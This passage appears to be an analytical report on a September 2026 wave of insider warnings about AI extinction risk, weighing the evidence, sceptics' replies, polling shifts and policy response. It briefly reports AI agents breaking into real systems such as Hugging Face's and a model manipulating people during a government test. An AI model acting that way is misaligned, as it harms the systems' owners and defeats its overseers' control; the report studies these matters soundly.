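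The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In a CBS News television interview (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026), he accused the industry of having lied about the risks for too long. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably to the essay. On 15 September *TIME* published its cover story, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026).

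### New evidence and new speakers

Most of the new evidence about AI itself had appeared before Coxon resigned. In an interview for *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), he said he left because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and was not under control. He said no single breakthrough had prompted the decision.

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Already public | New |
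|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | Companies and METR describe models breaking into real systems | Warnings that this could happen | Evidence that it had happened |
| 8 September | Coxon warns of a race and of insiders' fear of extinction | The race, the fear and earlier resignations over both | A person who gave up shares to say so |
| 8–9 September | Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade | Similar estimates by AI researchers, without a date | The speaker's position, and the admission that Anthropic had no plan |
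| 9 September | Marks reports that senior staff worry more | That many staff worry | A claim about who worries most, which outsiders could not check |
| 11 September | Benton resigns | His agreement with Coxon | A second resignation |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress | Both of his reasons, and Anthropic's June proposal | The botnet forecast, and a commitment to outside evaluators |

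Some of the older support that reporters could find for Hubinger's number was weak. Nolan compared it with a 10% figure from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which had spread in 2023 as "half of AI researchers". Both times, the figure was reported without the survey's response rate.

The week's warnings were also about different harms. Coxon and Hubinger warned of extinction within a decade or less, while the only dated forecast in Amodei's opening argument was about economic damage from a botnet. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, grouped Amodei and Coxon under the prediction that something terrifying could happen within months. Readers who concluded that both insiders expected the same catastrophe on the same schedule would have overestimated how far they agreed.

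Garfinkle (2026) argued in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* that the message was old and that people were now scared enough to believe it. The message was old, apart from the details in the table. Polls can test the claim about public opinion better than view counts can.

### Why a resignation can change minds

An outsider could reasonably have become more worried when Coxon resigned, even though he reported no new facts about AI. To learn from an insider's warning, outsiders must judge whether the insider is sincere and whether insiders' worries are a good guide to the danger. Giving something up is evidence of sincerity, and Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*), while the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2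 trillion.

Suppose Hana thinks there is a 20% chance that AI poses a serious danger. She assumes that an AI company employee has a 60% chance of becoming worried if the danger is serious and a 30% chance if it is not. If she knew for certain that a particular employee was worried, she would raise her estimate to 33%.

But Hana suspects that some insiders talk up the danger to make their products sound powerful. She guesses that 60% of worried insiders and 40% of unworried ones would warn the public, so a warning alone moves her only from 20% to 22%. Hardly any unworried insider would resign in protest. If 2% of worried insiders and 0.1% of the others would do so, a resignation takes her to 32%. No sacrifice can take her beyond 33%, because it can only prove that the person is sincere.

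Hana should also consider how many people were in a position to resign. Under her assumptions, a company with 5,000 such insiders would see about 62 resignations if the danger is serious and about 34 if it is not. Somebody would resign in either case, so news of one resignation should hardly change her view. She would learn more from the total number of resignations, or from whether someone she had picked out beforehand resigned. The journalists who covered Coxon did not pick him out beforehand.

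*The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes a reply in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer questioned how much Coxon could have learned "after six weeks on the job". Accounts of Coxon's time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months, although he had trained models at OpenAI before that. Bremmer's point is about Coxon's knowledge, so giving up shares doesn't answer it. If people with Coxon's experience would be worried 50% of the time when the danger is serious and 40% of the time when it is not, even complete confidence in his sincerity would raise Hana's probability of serious danger only from 20% to 24%.

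Hubinger and Marks gave up less, since they kept their jobs, but they knew more about alignment. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan was also bad publicity for a company that markets itself on safety. A warning that AI is terrifyingly powerful may attract investors, but an admission that nobody knows how to control it seems less likely to.

paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a software developer's blog post that reconstructs the week, thinks these replies explain why Coxon's post spread so much further than earlier ones. When others had resigned, their former colleagues had mostly kept quiet. The post borrows a term from Mowshowitz, who called the episode a preference cascade, in which people who privately hold a view begin to state it once they see others doing so safely. What changes is mainly what people say, as happened with the laboratory theory of COVID-19 in 2021. Hubinger's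 wording supports this reading, because he wrote about what "we really do earnestly believe", and so does the July letter.

Outsiders who had assumed that company warnings were salesmanship still learned that some senior staff meant them. It is less certain that the replies caused the post to spread so widely, because a hit is easy to explain afterwards, as in the Music Lab experiment. Lichtenberg also notes that, this time, politicians from both parties were ready to take up the subject. The summer's break-ins had also prepared the audience.

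### Copying or shared evidence

The order of events suggests that few insiders took their views from Coxon. The July letter, Anthropic's June proposal and the surveys all came before his post. By 10 September Anthropic had also announced that it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned. That is a short time for a company to decide to let outside evaluators in, so Anthropic had probably been considering the commitment for some time, though Coxon's post may well have affected when Amodei announced it.

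Coxon and Amodei also cited the same reasons, faster progress and poor control, and both pointed to events that summer. People responding separately to the same events would do this, but so would people who work in the same building and talk every day. The best evidence that the claim of faster progress had a basis beyond conversations among colleagues came later, in METR's report on Anthropic.

Still, Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Amodei should count as far fewer than five independent opinions. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, their opinions would provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The 0.5 is a guess, but all five had recently worked for the same company and heard the same arguments there, so their errors are probably correlated. Readers also couldn't see how many other Anthropic employees disagreed with Hubinger and chose not to post.

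Some of the early attention was organised. *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared, and three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes, according to paddo. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, describes an apparent "coordinated effort" to publicise the resignation. paddo replies that newspapers often agree in advance when to publish an interview, and that people who resign with a public message usually arrange this. Coordination can explain the attention in the first hour, but not why people still employed at Anthropic backed him under their own names, unless they were part of the plan, and nobody has produced evidence that they were.

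News coverage then gave Coxon more authority than he had claimed. The Associated Press's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) counted him as one of "two former Anthropic safety researchers", although he had worked on pretraining. *Fortune*'s headline for an earlier Associated Press story mentioned what he had seen in three years "at the lab", but he had spent most of those years at OpenAI. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) called Hubinger Coxon's boss, but Hubinger ran alignment research, not pretraining.

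It is harder to find people outside the San Francisco AI community who reached the same view independently. The United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, called that week for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, but that is a much weaker claim than Coxon's. European readers persuaded by Amodei were mostly reading his own essay, which Puel (2026) published in full in French, in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, on the day it came out. On 3 October, Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. But Geoffrey Irving was not really an outsider either, since he had previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

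Facts about the break-ins did come from more varied sources. Hugging Face, the victim, published its own account, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident in which an Anthropic model had manipulated people during a test.

The best outside comparison for the size of the danger comes from estimates that people gave before September and not as public warnings. The medians were 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 and 0.38% among the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, so most of these people thought the risk was much smaller than Hubinger or Irving did. Some of that gap may reflect what insiders had seen by 2026, and some may come from their years among people who share the worry.

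### The case against deferring

In *Some of All Fears*, technology commentator Andrew Sharp (2026) makes the fullest argument that outsiders should discount the September warnings. He was answering a podcast host who took the warnings seriously because they came from the people building the technology. Sharp thinks this is backwards. He describes AI's leaders as intelligent ideologues who have little experience outside the "echo chamber" of San Francisco's AI industry and present every event that seems to confirm their fears in the most ominous terms. He argues that nobody owes them "deference by default".

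He cites their record as evidence. In 2019 Amodei and colleagues, then at OpenAI, thought the model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, although it was weak by today's standards. In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Sharp calls such fears vague and unfalsifiable.

Sharp also considers the practical steps a catastrophe would require. Making a biological weapon is very difficult. Several people must confirm an order to launch a nuclear weapon. Many banks and other large companies keep offline backups, so an attacker could not wipe out all their records. He accepts that self-improving AI will probably exist soon, and that rogue agents might one day roam the internet and scam people for money, but he doubts that they would have malicious aims of their own or that people would be unable to stop them.

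Sharp is right that outsiders should not defer by default, because people who work in the same industry only weakly confirm one another's claims when they agree. But outsiders can discount a source without ignoring it, and even Hana, who was suspicious of insiders, had reason to move a little toward their view. Some of the claims also need no deference, because OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and the British institute all published accounts of what the models did. Sharp disputes how much the Hugging Face incident matters, given that the damage was small, but not that it happened.

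Amodei's essay had already addressed that point, attributing the small amount of damage to the agents' limited abilities. The disagreement is therefore about whether safeguards that stop people would also stop systems much more capable than people. A break-in by weaker systems is good evidence that AI can pursue aims that nobody gave it, but poor evidence about who would win a later contest with more capable ones. Sharp's examples of physical and human barriers make a strong case that systems like today's could be stopped, but the people he criticises would answer that they are worried about much more capable systems.

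The false alarms deserve weight, but they are mainly about harm rather than capability. Todd's rule of thumb for capability forecasts was to allow company leaders up to three times as long as they predict, which would put Amodei's botnet capability before September 2029. Amodei's forecast is also specific enough to be proved wrong, because researchers can test in sealed networks whether AI agents can take over large numbers of machines. Sharp's complaint fits the extinction estimates better, because a year without a disaster would be almost no evidence against them.

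The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026), by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, compares the alarm to a prank from his student days. He and some friends ran into a crowded computer room and shouted that a virus was spreading. People pulled out cables and fled, and the pranksters could not stop the panic. The story shows how easily frightened people copy one another when they can't check a claim. It fits September less well, because Coxon appears to have believed his own warning and readers could look up the incidents behind it.

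Other sceptics objected that the claims were vague. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (Benthall, 2026), Sebastian Benthall notes that risk analysts multiply the likelihood of a hazard by the exposure to it and the vulnerability of whatever is exposed. He argues that the warnings specified only the exposure, which was everybody, and that "AI" does not describe a hazard precisely enough to estimate its probability. He also asks what outcome could be similarly bad to extinction. This is a fair criticism of Hubinger's 10%, which came without a calculation that anyone could check, but it applies much less to the botnet.

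Several critics suspected a commercial motive, as David Sacks had in 2025 when he accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Tenbarge (2026) describes a billionaires' campaign to profit from panic in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, and Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning of extinction also advertises the technology's power. The charge fits Amodei, who had a great deal to gain from a successful share sale, better than it fits Coxon. Gizmodo mocked Coxon in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* but reported that he would gain nothing if his words raised Anthropic's value.

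Dave Karpf, a long-standing critic of technology executives, granted that Amodei's concern was genuine and agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But he objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under a plan from the leading company. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage, and the leading company has the most advantage to protect. Someone can accept everything Coxon said about the danger and still agree with Karpf about self-regulation.

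Sceptical articles can share sources too. *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026) referred readers to Gary Marcus for a fuller rebuttal, and Benthall referred them to the computer scientist Cal Newport. Ten sceptical articles that share sources are not ten separate judgments, just as ten posts by Anthropic staff would not be.

### October and November

Attention to Coxon's post itself faded within days. When Forlini (2026) wrote about it on the afternoon of 10 September, less than two days after it appeared, it had more than 150 million views. By the morning of the 13th it had 169 million, so by the time Amodei's essay came out, it was gaining views at about a tenth of its earlier daily rate.

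The subject outlasted the post because new events kept reviving it. Benton's resignation, Amodei's essay and the *TIME* cover each gave editors reason to return to it in the first week, and METR's report did so in November. Much of what was published in between was argument. In October Irving's essay appeared in *TIME* and Serazio's reply of sorts in *Fortune*, while Ball argued in the British magazine *Prospect*, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, that the industry itself had imposed the story of extinction. On 23 November the psychologist Steven Pinker published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom (Pinker, 2026). Two days later Amodei accused rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*.

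A run of articles like this is only a rough measure of attention, since a few committed writers can keep a debate going after most readers have lost interest. Still, it suggests that attention declined more slowly than in 2023, when talk of extinction gave way to talk of chatbots at work and school. One likely reason is that the 2023 warnings were mostly about systems that did not yet exist, while in 2026 companies kept disclosing things their own systems had done.

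At the end of November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). By then outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and voluntary commitments signed at the White House had recommended similar steps to other companies. Amodei now proposed laws that would, among other things, limit how fast AI may improve itself. He still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, so he supported Coxon's idea of a temporary ban no more than he had in September.

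## How far public opinion followed

Politicians, journalists and AI executives took up the September 2026 warnings within days. Only polls that asked the same question in the same words before and after the warnings can show whether public opinion moved as fast. Several of the polls that made headlines that month were one-offs, which measure how many people hold a view but not whether opinion has changed.

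### Before and after the September warnings

The best-timed comparison comes from Ipsos polls of Americans about AI for Reuters. Reuters reported in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) that 39% of adults said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier. Ipsos polled 1,277 people online over the four days to 20 September, after Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and the *TIME* cover story.

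The poll has a margin of error of three percentage points either way. A change between two polls is less certain than either result, because both contain error. If the August poll was equally precise, the margin for the change is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

The true change could therefore be anything from a one-point fall to a seven-point rise. If nobody had changed their mind, two polls like these would still differ by three points or more about one time in six. Reuters described 39% as the highest figure so far, but the series began only in March.

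In the same poll, 69% said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Even if the whole rise in negative views was real and came from this group, only about one in 23 of them, on net, would have moved to a negative view. A larger shift was possible, since half of all respondents chose neither "negative" nor "positive".

The change may be small partly because the question asks about AI's impact now, whereas Coxon and Hubinger warned about what AI might do within a decade. Someone who had just become afraid of extinction could still think AI was doing no harm today. August is also an imperfect baseline, because news of the summer's break-ins had already started to come out.

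In September, 55% of respondents said that slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13% said it would be bad. Amodei's campaign may not explain this result, because a majority seems to have wanted a slower pace months before he asked for one. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a January Fox News poll in which 59% thought AI was moving too quickly for the government to regulate it properly.

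YouGov, another polling company, described a faster change in the title of its report on a poll for *The Economist*, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Between 18 and 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". In February, a poll in the same series found that 58% of Americans trusted AI little or not at all (YouGov, 2026). The February result can't serve as a baseline for September's, because people can distrust a chatbot's answers without thinking that AI poses a serious danger.

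In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its findings to the week's warnings. But British concern was already growing before September, so a further rise that month could be the same trend continuing. Lancaster University's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* quotes Aman Navani, an analyst at its Work Foundation, as reporting that adults increasingly thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. One in three thought AI could put their own job at risk, and 54% were worried about employment in general, up 13 points from a year earlier.

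The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to the same core questions from 1,330 Americans in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. The second round ended on 19 July, before the summer's break-ins were widely understood. A third round with the same wording would be a better test. It would measure the combined effect of the break-ins and the warnings, though it could not separate them.

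### Changes over months and years

Opinion has moved more over longer periods, and not always towards alarm. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports an annual survey with Bentley University that asks people whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share choosing "more harm" was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The eight-point rise in the last year is much more than chance would normally produce in a survey of this size (3,270 respondents in 2026).

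Gallup questioned those people in early May 2026, four months before Coxon resigned, so the September warnings did not turn them against AI. Unfamiliarity probably did not either, since the share of Americans who consider themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026.

The overall figures for 2023 and 2026 are almost equal, but the age mix of the people choosing "more harm" changed. Among adults under 30, the share was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. If about a fifth of adults are under 30, the share among older adults must have fallen by five or six points between 2023 and 2026 for the total to stay almost the same. Young adults also turned negative a year before the rest, while the country as a whole was still becoming more positive about AI.

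Jobs are a plausible reason. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years rose from 62% to 75%, and the share who expected it to add jobs fell from 14% to 5%. People looking for a first job may be responding to what they see, or they may have read the same predictions about entry-level work. Gallup did not ask people where they got their views, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

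An earlier shift in Switzerland followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman et al., 2025) surveyed 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 about the use of AI in seven kinds of decision, then put the same questions to a new sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. Both surveys matched the sample to the population by age, gender and language region, and opened with the same explanation of AI. A change of wording, which often makes polls from before and after ChatGPT hard to compare, therefore can't explain the shift.

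The share of Swiss respondents who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans to decide without any AI rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations. Opinions also diverged within the country, with wider gaps between men and women, between people with more and less education, and between language regions.

The study has no comparison group of people who missed the boom, so it cannot show that ChatGPT itself caused the change. The 17 months between the surveys also included the pause letter and the extinction statement. The researchers measured willingness to let AI make decisions, which is only loosely related to fear of a catastrophe.

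Baumann and colleagues found that the share of Swiss news articles mentioning AI roughly tripled during the boom, while most people's answers to the survey stayed the same. Headline counts would therefore have greatly overstated the change in public opinion.

| Repeated question | Earlier | Later | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | +3 |
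| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31%, 2025 | 39%, 2026 | +8 |
| AI will reduce US jobs over ten years (Gallup) | 73%, 2025 | 79%, 2026 | +6 |
| Some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31%, 2025 | 27%, 2026 | −4 |
| Confidence that the US government can regulate AI (Fox News, in RealClearPolling) | 39%, 2023 | 36%, 2026 | −3 |
| AI "not acceptable at all" in decisions (Baumann and colleagues) | 23%, early 2022 | 30%, mid-2023 | +7 |

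RealClearPolling wrote that Americans "increasingly believe" the government will be unable to regulate AI, based on a three-point change in three years. Two ordinary polls can easily differ by that much when opinion hasn't changed.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll's three-point rise in one month is fast compared with Gallup's eight points in a year, which is about two-thirds of a point a month. An existing trend at Gallup's rate would explain less than a quarter of the rise. If the rise continues at three points a month into the winter, the public will have moved much faster than it did before September, but one month's figure is too imprecise to show whether the pace has changed.

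### Political sorting

On the question closest to the September warnings, concern rose among American liberals but barely changed among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 that AI could cause the end of humanity, compared with 61% in 2026. Among conservatives, the figure was 45% in 2023 and 44% in 2026.

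This would appear in a national figure as a moderate rise in concern. If liberals are a third of the sample, their 19-point rise adds about six points to the national total even if nobody else changes their mind. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that the whole country had become slightly more worried, when concern had risen a great deal in one group and had not changed in another.

The difference weakens the case that a common shock explains the rise, because conservatives lived through the same three years of new models and widely reported incidents. They may have seen different coverage, as the contrasting stories about AI misuse in left- and right-wing outlets suggest, or drawn different conclusions from the same news. People may also judge a technology partly by the politicians who favour it, and the president was a Democrat in 2023 and a Republican in 2026. The survey results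 fit all of these explanations. The two samples also contained different people, and some people may have changed how they describe their politics between the surveys.

The partisan gap depends heavily on the question. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, a gap of seven points. In the September poll for *The Economist*, the gap on whether AI's risks are "very serious" was 24 points. Because the questions differ, these results don't show that the parties moved 17 points apart over the summer. The September figures count only people who chose the strongest answer, which committed partisans may be more likely to do.

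Earlier surveys mostly found small partisan differences. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue", much as it had in 2022. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), found in 2025 that 38% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to do more harm than good to the economy. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* which found that beliefs about AI's economic effects already tended to follow existing political divisions in North America, and that politicians could easily exploit this.

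Republicans are more likely than other political groups to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but their trust also fell the most in Gallup's survey, from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026. Conservatives may be losing confidence in AI companies without becoming more afraid of extinction.

If sorting continues, beliefs could shift together within each camp, driven by the sources its members trust. Agreement across camps would then be better evidence than agreement within one.

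### What the question does to the answer

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys about AI for Our World in Data. Four used randomly recruited panels, and one called random telephone numbers. All five found more negative views than positive, but the size of the difference varied widely.

| Survey, 2026 | People | Negative answer | Middle answer | Positive answer |
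|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, 4–11 May | 3,270 | 39% more harm than good | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% more harm than good | Not offered | 34% |

Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer, which many people took, and only 9% gave a positive one. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and about a third of its respondents were positive. Among those who took a side, 85% were negative in Pew's survey, 81% in Gallup's and 62% in Quinnipiac's. People who choose a middle answer may therefore be more positive about AI than those who take a side. But Quinnipiac's survey also differed in asking about people's day-to-day lives and in interviewing them by telephone, where admitting enthusiasm or doubt to a stranger may feel different from ticking a box.

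Adding a middle answer between one survey and the next could make many optimists seem to disappear. Comparing Quinnipiac's 55% in March with Gallup's 39% in May would likewise give the false impression that concern had collapsed. The 39% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll in September does not confirm Gallup's figure, because the two polls asked different questions.

Small changes to how a survey question introduces AI can also affect the answers. When Pew first asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI, in November 2021, about twice as many were concerned as excited. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. In 2021, Pew had asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that they learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. In 2026, it asked only about artificial intelligence. Pew treats the results as one trend, and the wording is unlikely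 to explain all of such a large change, but it may explain some of it.

Answers also depend on who the question describes as being at risk. In the Wisconsin survey, 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7% considered it that risky for the average American. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that seven in ten Britons worried about AI's economic effects but were somewhat less concerned about their own jobs.

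Poll results depend on how respondents are recruited as well as on the question. Roser left out polls based on panels that anyone can join, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked the same question of its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. YouGov's panel is open to volunteers, so its estimate of how many liberals fear extinction deserves more caution than the change in that estimate since 2023, because a bias that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out when measuring change.

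### What the one-off polls measured

Several widely reported September polls measured only levels of opinion, not changes in it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38% "very concerned" and 35% "somewhat concerned"), and that 86% wanted independent safety standards for AI companies.

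Roser reasonably describes the result as showing that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival, but it does not show how large they think the risk is. A superforecaster who puts the chance of extinction below 1% could honestly say "somewhat concerned", and so could Hubinger, who puts it above 10%. In *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), YouGov asked Britons on 10 September whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". People who agree that the chance is 5% could disagree on whether that is realistic.

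Some reporters presented a single poll result as a change in opinion. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. People can think that without being terrified, and "now" implies that they used to think otherwise, which a single poll cannot show. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* discussed the same poll, so a reader who read both articles had seen only one survey. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) put the share who saw such a risk at about two-thirds.

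Even if the poll counted opinions perfectly, they might not be independent. If most of those two-thirds had formed their view from the same week of coverage, the poll would add almost nothing to the evidence that the warning was right.

After three weeks of talk about extinction, people still worried more about other things. Brian O'Neill, a computing professor at Quinnipiac, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs. In a poll that RealClearPolling described in February, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. People can move from one of these worries to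 another when the news changes without becoming more or less worried about AI overall.

### Experiments on persuasion

People who follow AI news differ from those who don't, so polls cannot show how a warning affects the people who hear it. An experiment can avoid this problem by choosing at random who receives the warning. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang did this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults, in a study summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many occupations, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, with a different year for each group. A control group received no date.

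Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, rated how worried they were, and gave their views on policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income. Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried or more supportive of any of the policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups and compared them with the control group, they found that the warnings modestly raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change policy preferences.

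Oddly, only the 2060 date raised worry significantly by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) that a distant date may have seemed more believable. This is a reasonable guess, but finding a statistically significant effect in one group and not in the other two does not show that the three effects differ. The university's title is also overstated, since the combined warnings did increase concern, and 79% of Americans in Gallup's 2026 survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

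The experiment was also too small to rule out changes of the size that polls record. If the groups were equal, each had about 610 people. For a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly divided, comparing two groups of that size would miss a five-point difference more often than not and reliably detect only a difference of about eight points or more, which is as large as the rise Gallup recorded over a year. The study is good evidence that one short text about an imminent deadline does not greatly change people's views, but weaker evidence that months of coverage from sources they trust would do nothing. The television studies from the pandemic suggest that such coverage would have some effect.

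Zhang had found similar resistance before ChatGPT existed. *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) describes three experiments in which she raised people's awareness of workplace automation. This did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it or reduce their opposition to globalisation. People may accept that a danger exists without wanting the government to do anything new about it.

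A longer and more personal appeal had a larger effect at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching anonymous surveys before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports that the respondents' average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

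The rise in the median from 50% to 70% makes the change look much larger than it was. Participants chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved up by one range. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| How much people had heard about the topic before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
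| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, as one would expect of people with few independent impressions to weigh against a confident speaker. After a single evening with one main source, they were more worried, and their confidence had risen the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. The result for experts rests on two people out of ten, and Kestin and Soares treat it as tentative.

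The study has no control group, and the speaker was one of its two authors. Some participants may have given higher answers because they felt they were expected to, although the anonymous survey reduces that pressure. People rated their earlier familiarity only after the talk, so a persuasive speaker could have changed how much they thought they had known.

The people who came to hear Soares were also already closer to his view than most of the public. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the 2023 statement, signed by Hinton and the company heads, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, as did 70% in a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters. Even in Soares's audience, most people's estimates did not change. Kestin and Soares did not survey the audience again weeks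 later, so nobody knows how many of the 29 kept their higher figure.

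## What swings in belief do to policy

The share of Americans who thought AI was harming society rose by about three percentage points between August and September 2026. In about two weeks that September, President Trump went from dismissing calls for AI regulation to signing a voluntary safety accord with AI companies. Policy can move faster than opinion because officials respond to how much attention an issue gets as well as to what people believe.

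### How alarm becomes a rule, and how the rule fades

The economist Anthony Downs described the issue-attention cycle in a 1972 essay on concern about the environment. At first only specialists and a few campaigners care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and politicians promise a solution. People gradually learn what the solution would cost and who would have to give something up, and they lose interest. Downs noticed that the agencies and programmes set up during the alarm usually survive this loss of interest.

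A law can also weaken without anyone repealing it. Superfund, the US law that followed the alarm at Love Canal, is still in force, but the taxes that paid for much of the clean-up expired at the end of 1995, and Congress did not restore them until 2021 and 2022.

Alarm alone does not produce a rule. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely separately. Someone can bring all three together during a short period called a policy window, so people who already have a proposal have a large advantage. For example, a California bill included outside audits of AI companies in 2024, two years before company heads agreed to them at the White House.

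In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described a pattern they called "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology. Most policies barely change for years, because politicians can attend to only a few subjects at once and leave the rest to a small circle of officials, companies and specialists. When a subject attracts wider attention, newcomers see it differently and policy changes a great deal at once. The change can be much larger than the latest evidence would justify, because it also makes up for years in which officials ignored earlier evidence.

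In 2012 the political scientist Moshe Maor defined policy over-reaction as policy that imposes social costs without benefits to offset them. Maor counts perceived costs and benefits as well as objective ones. This is awkward for AI because, if only perceptions counted, the same rule could be an over-reaction one year and a sensible precaution the next. It is fairer to ask whether the rule made sense on the evidence officials had when they adopted it.

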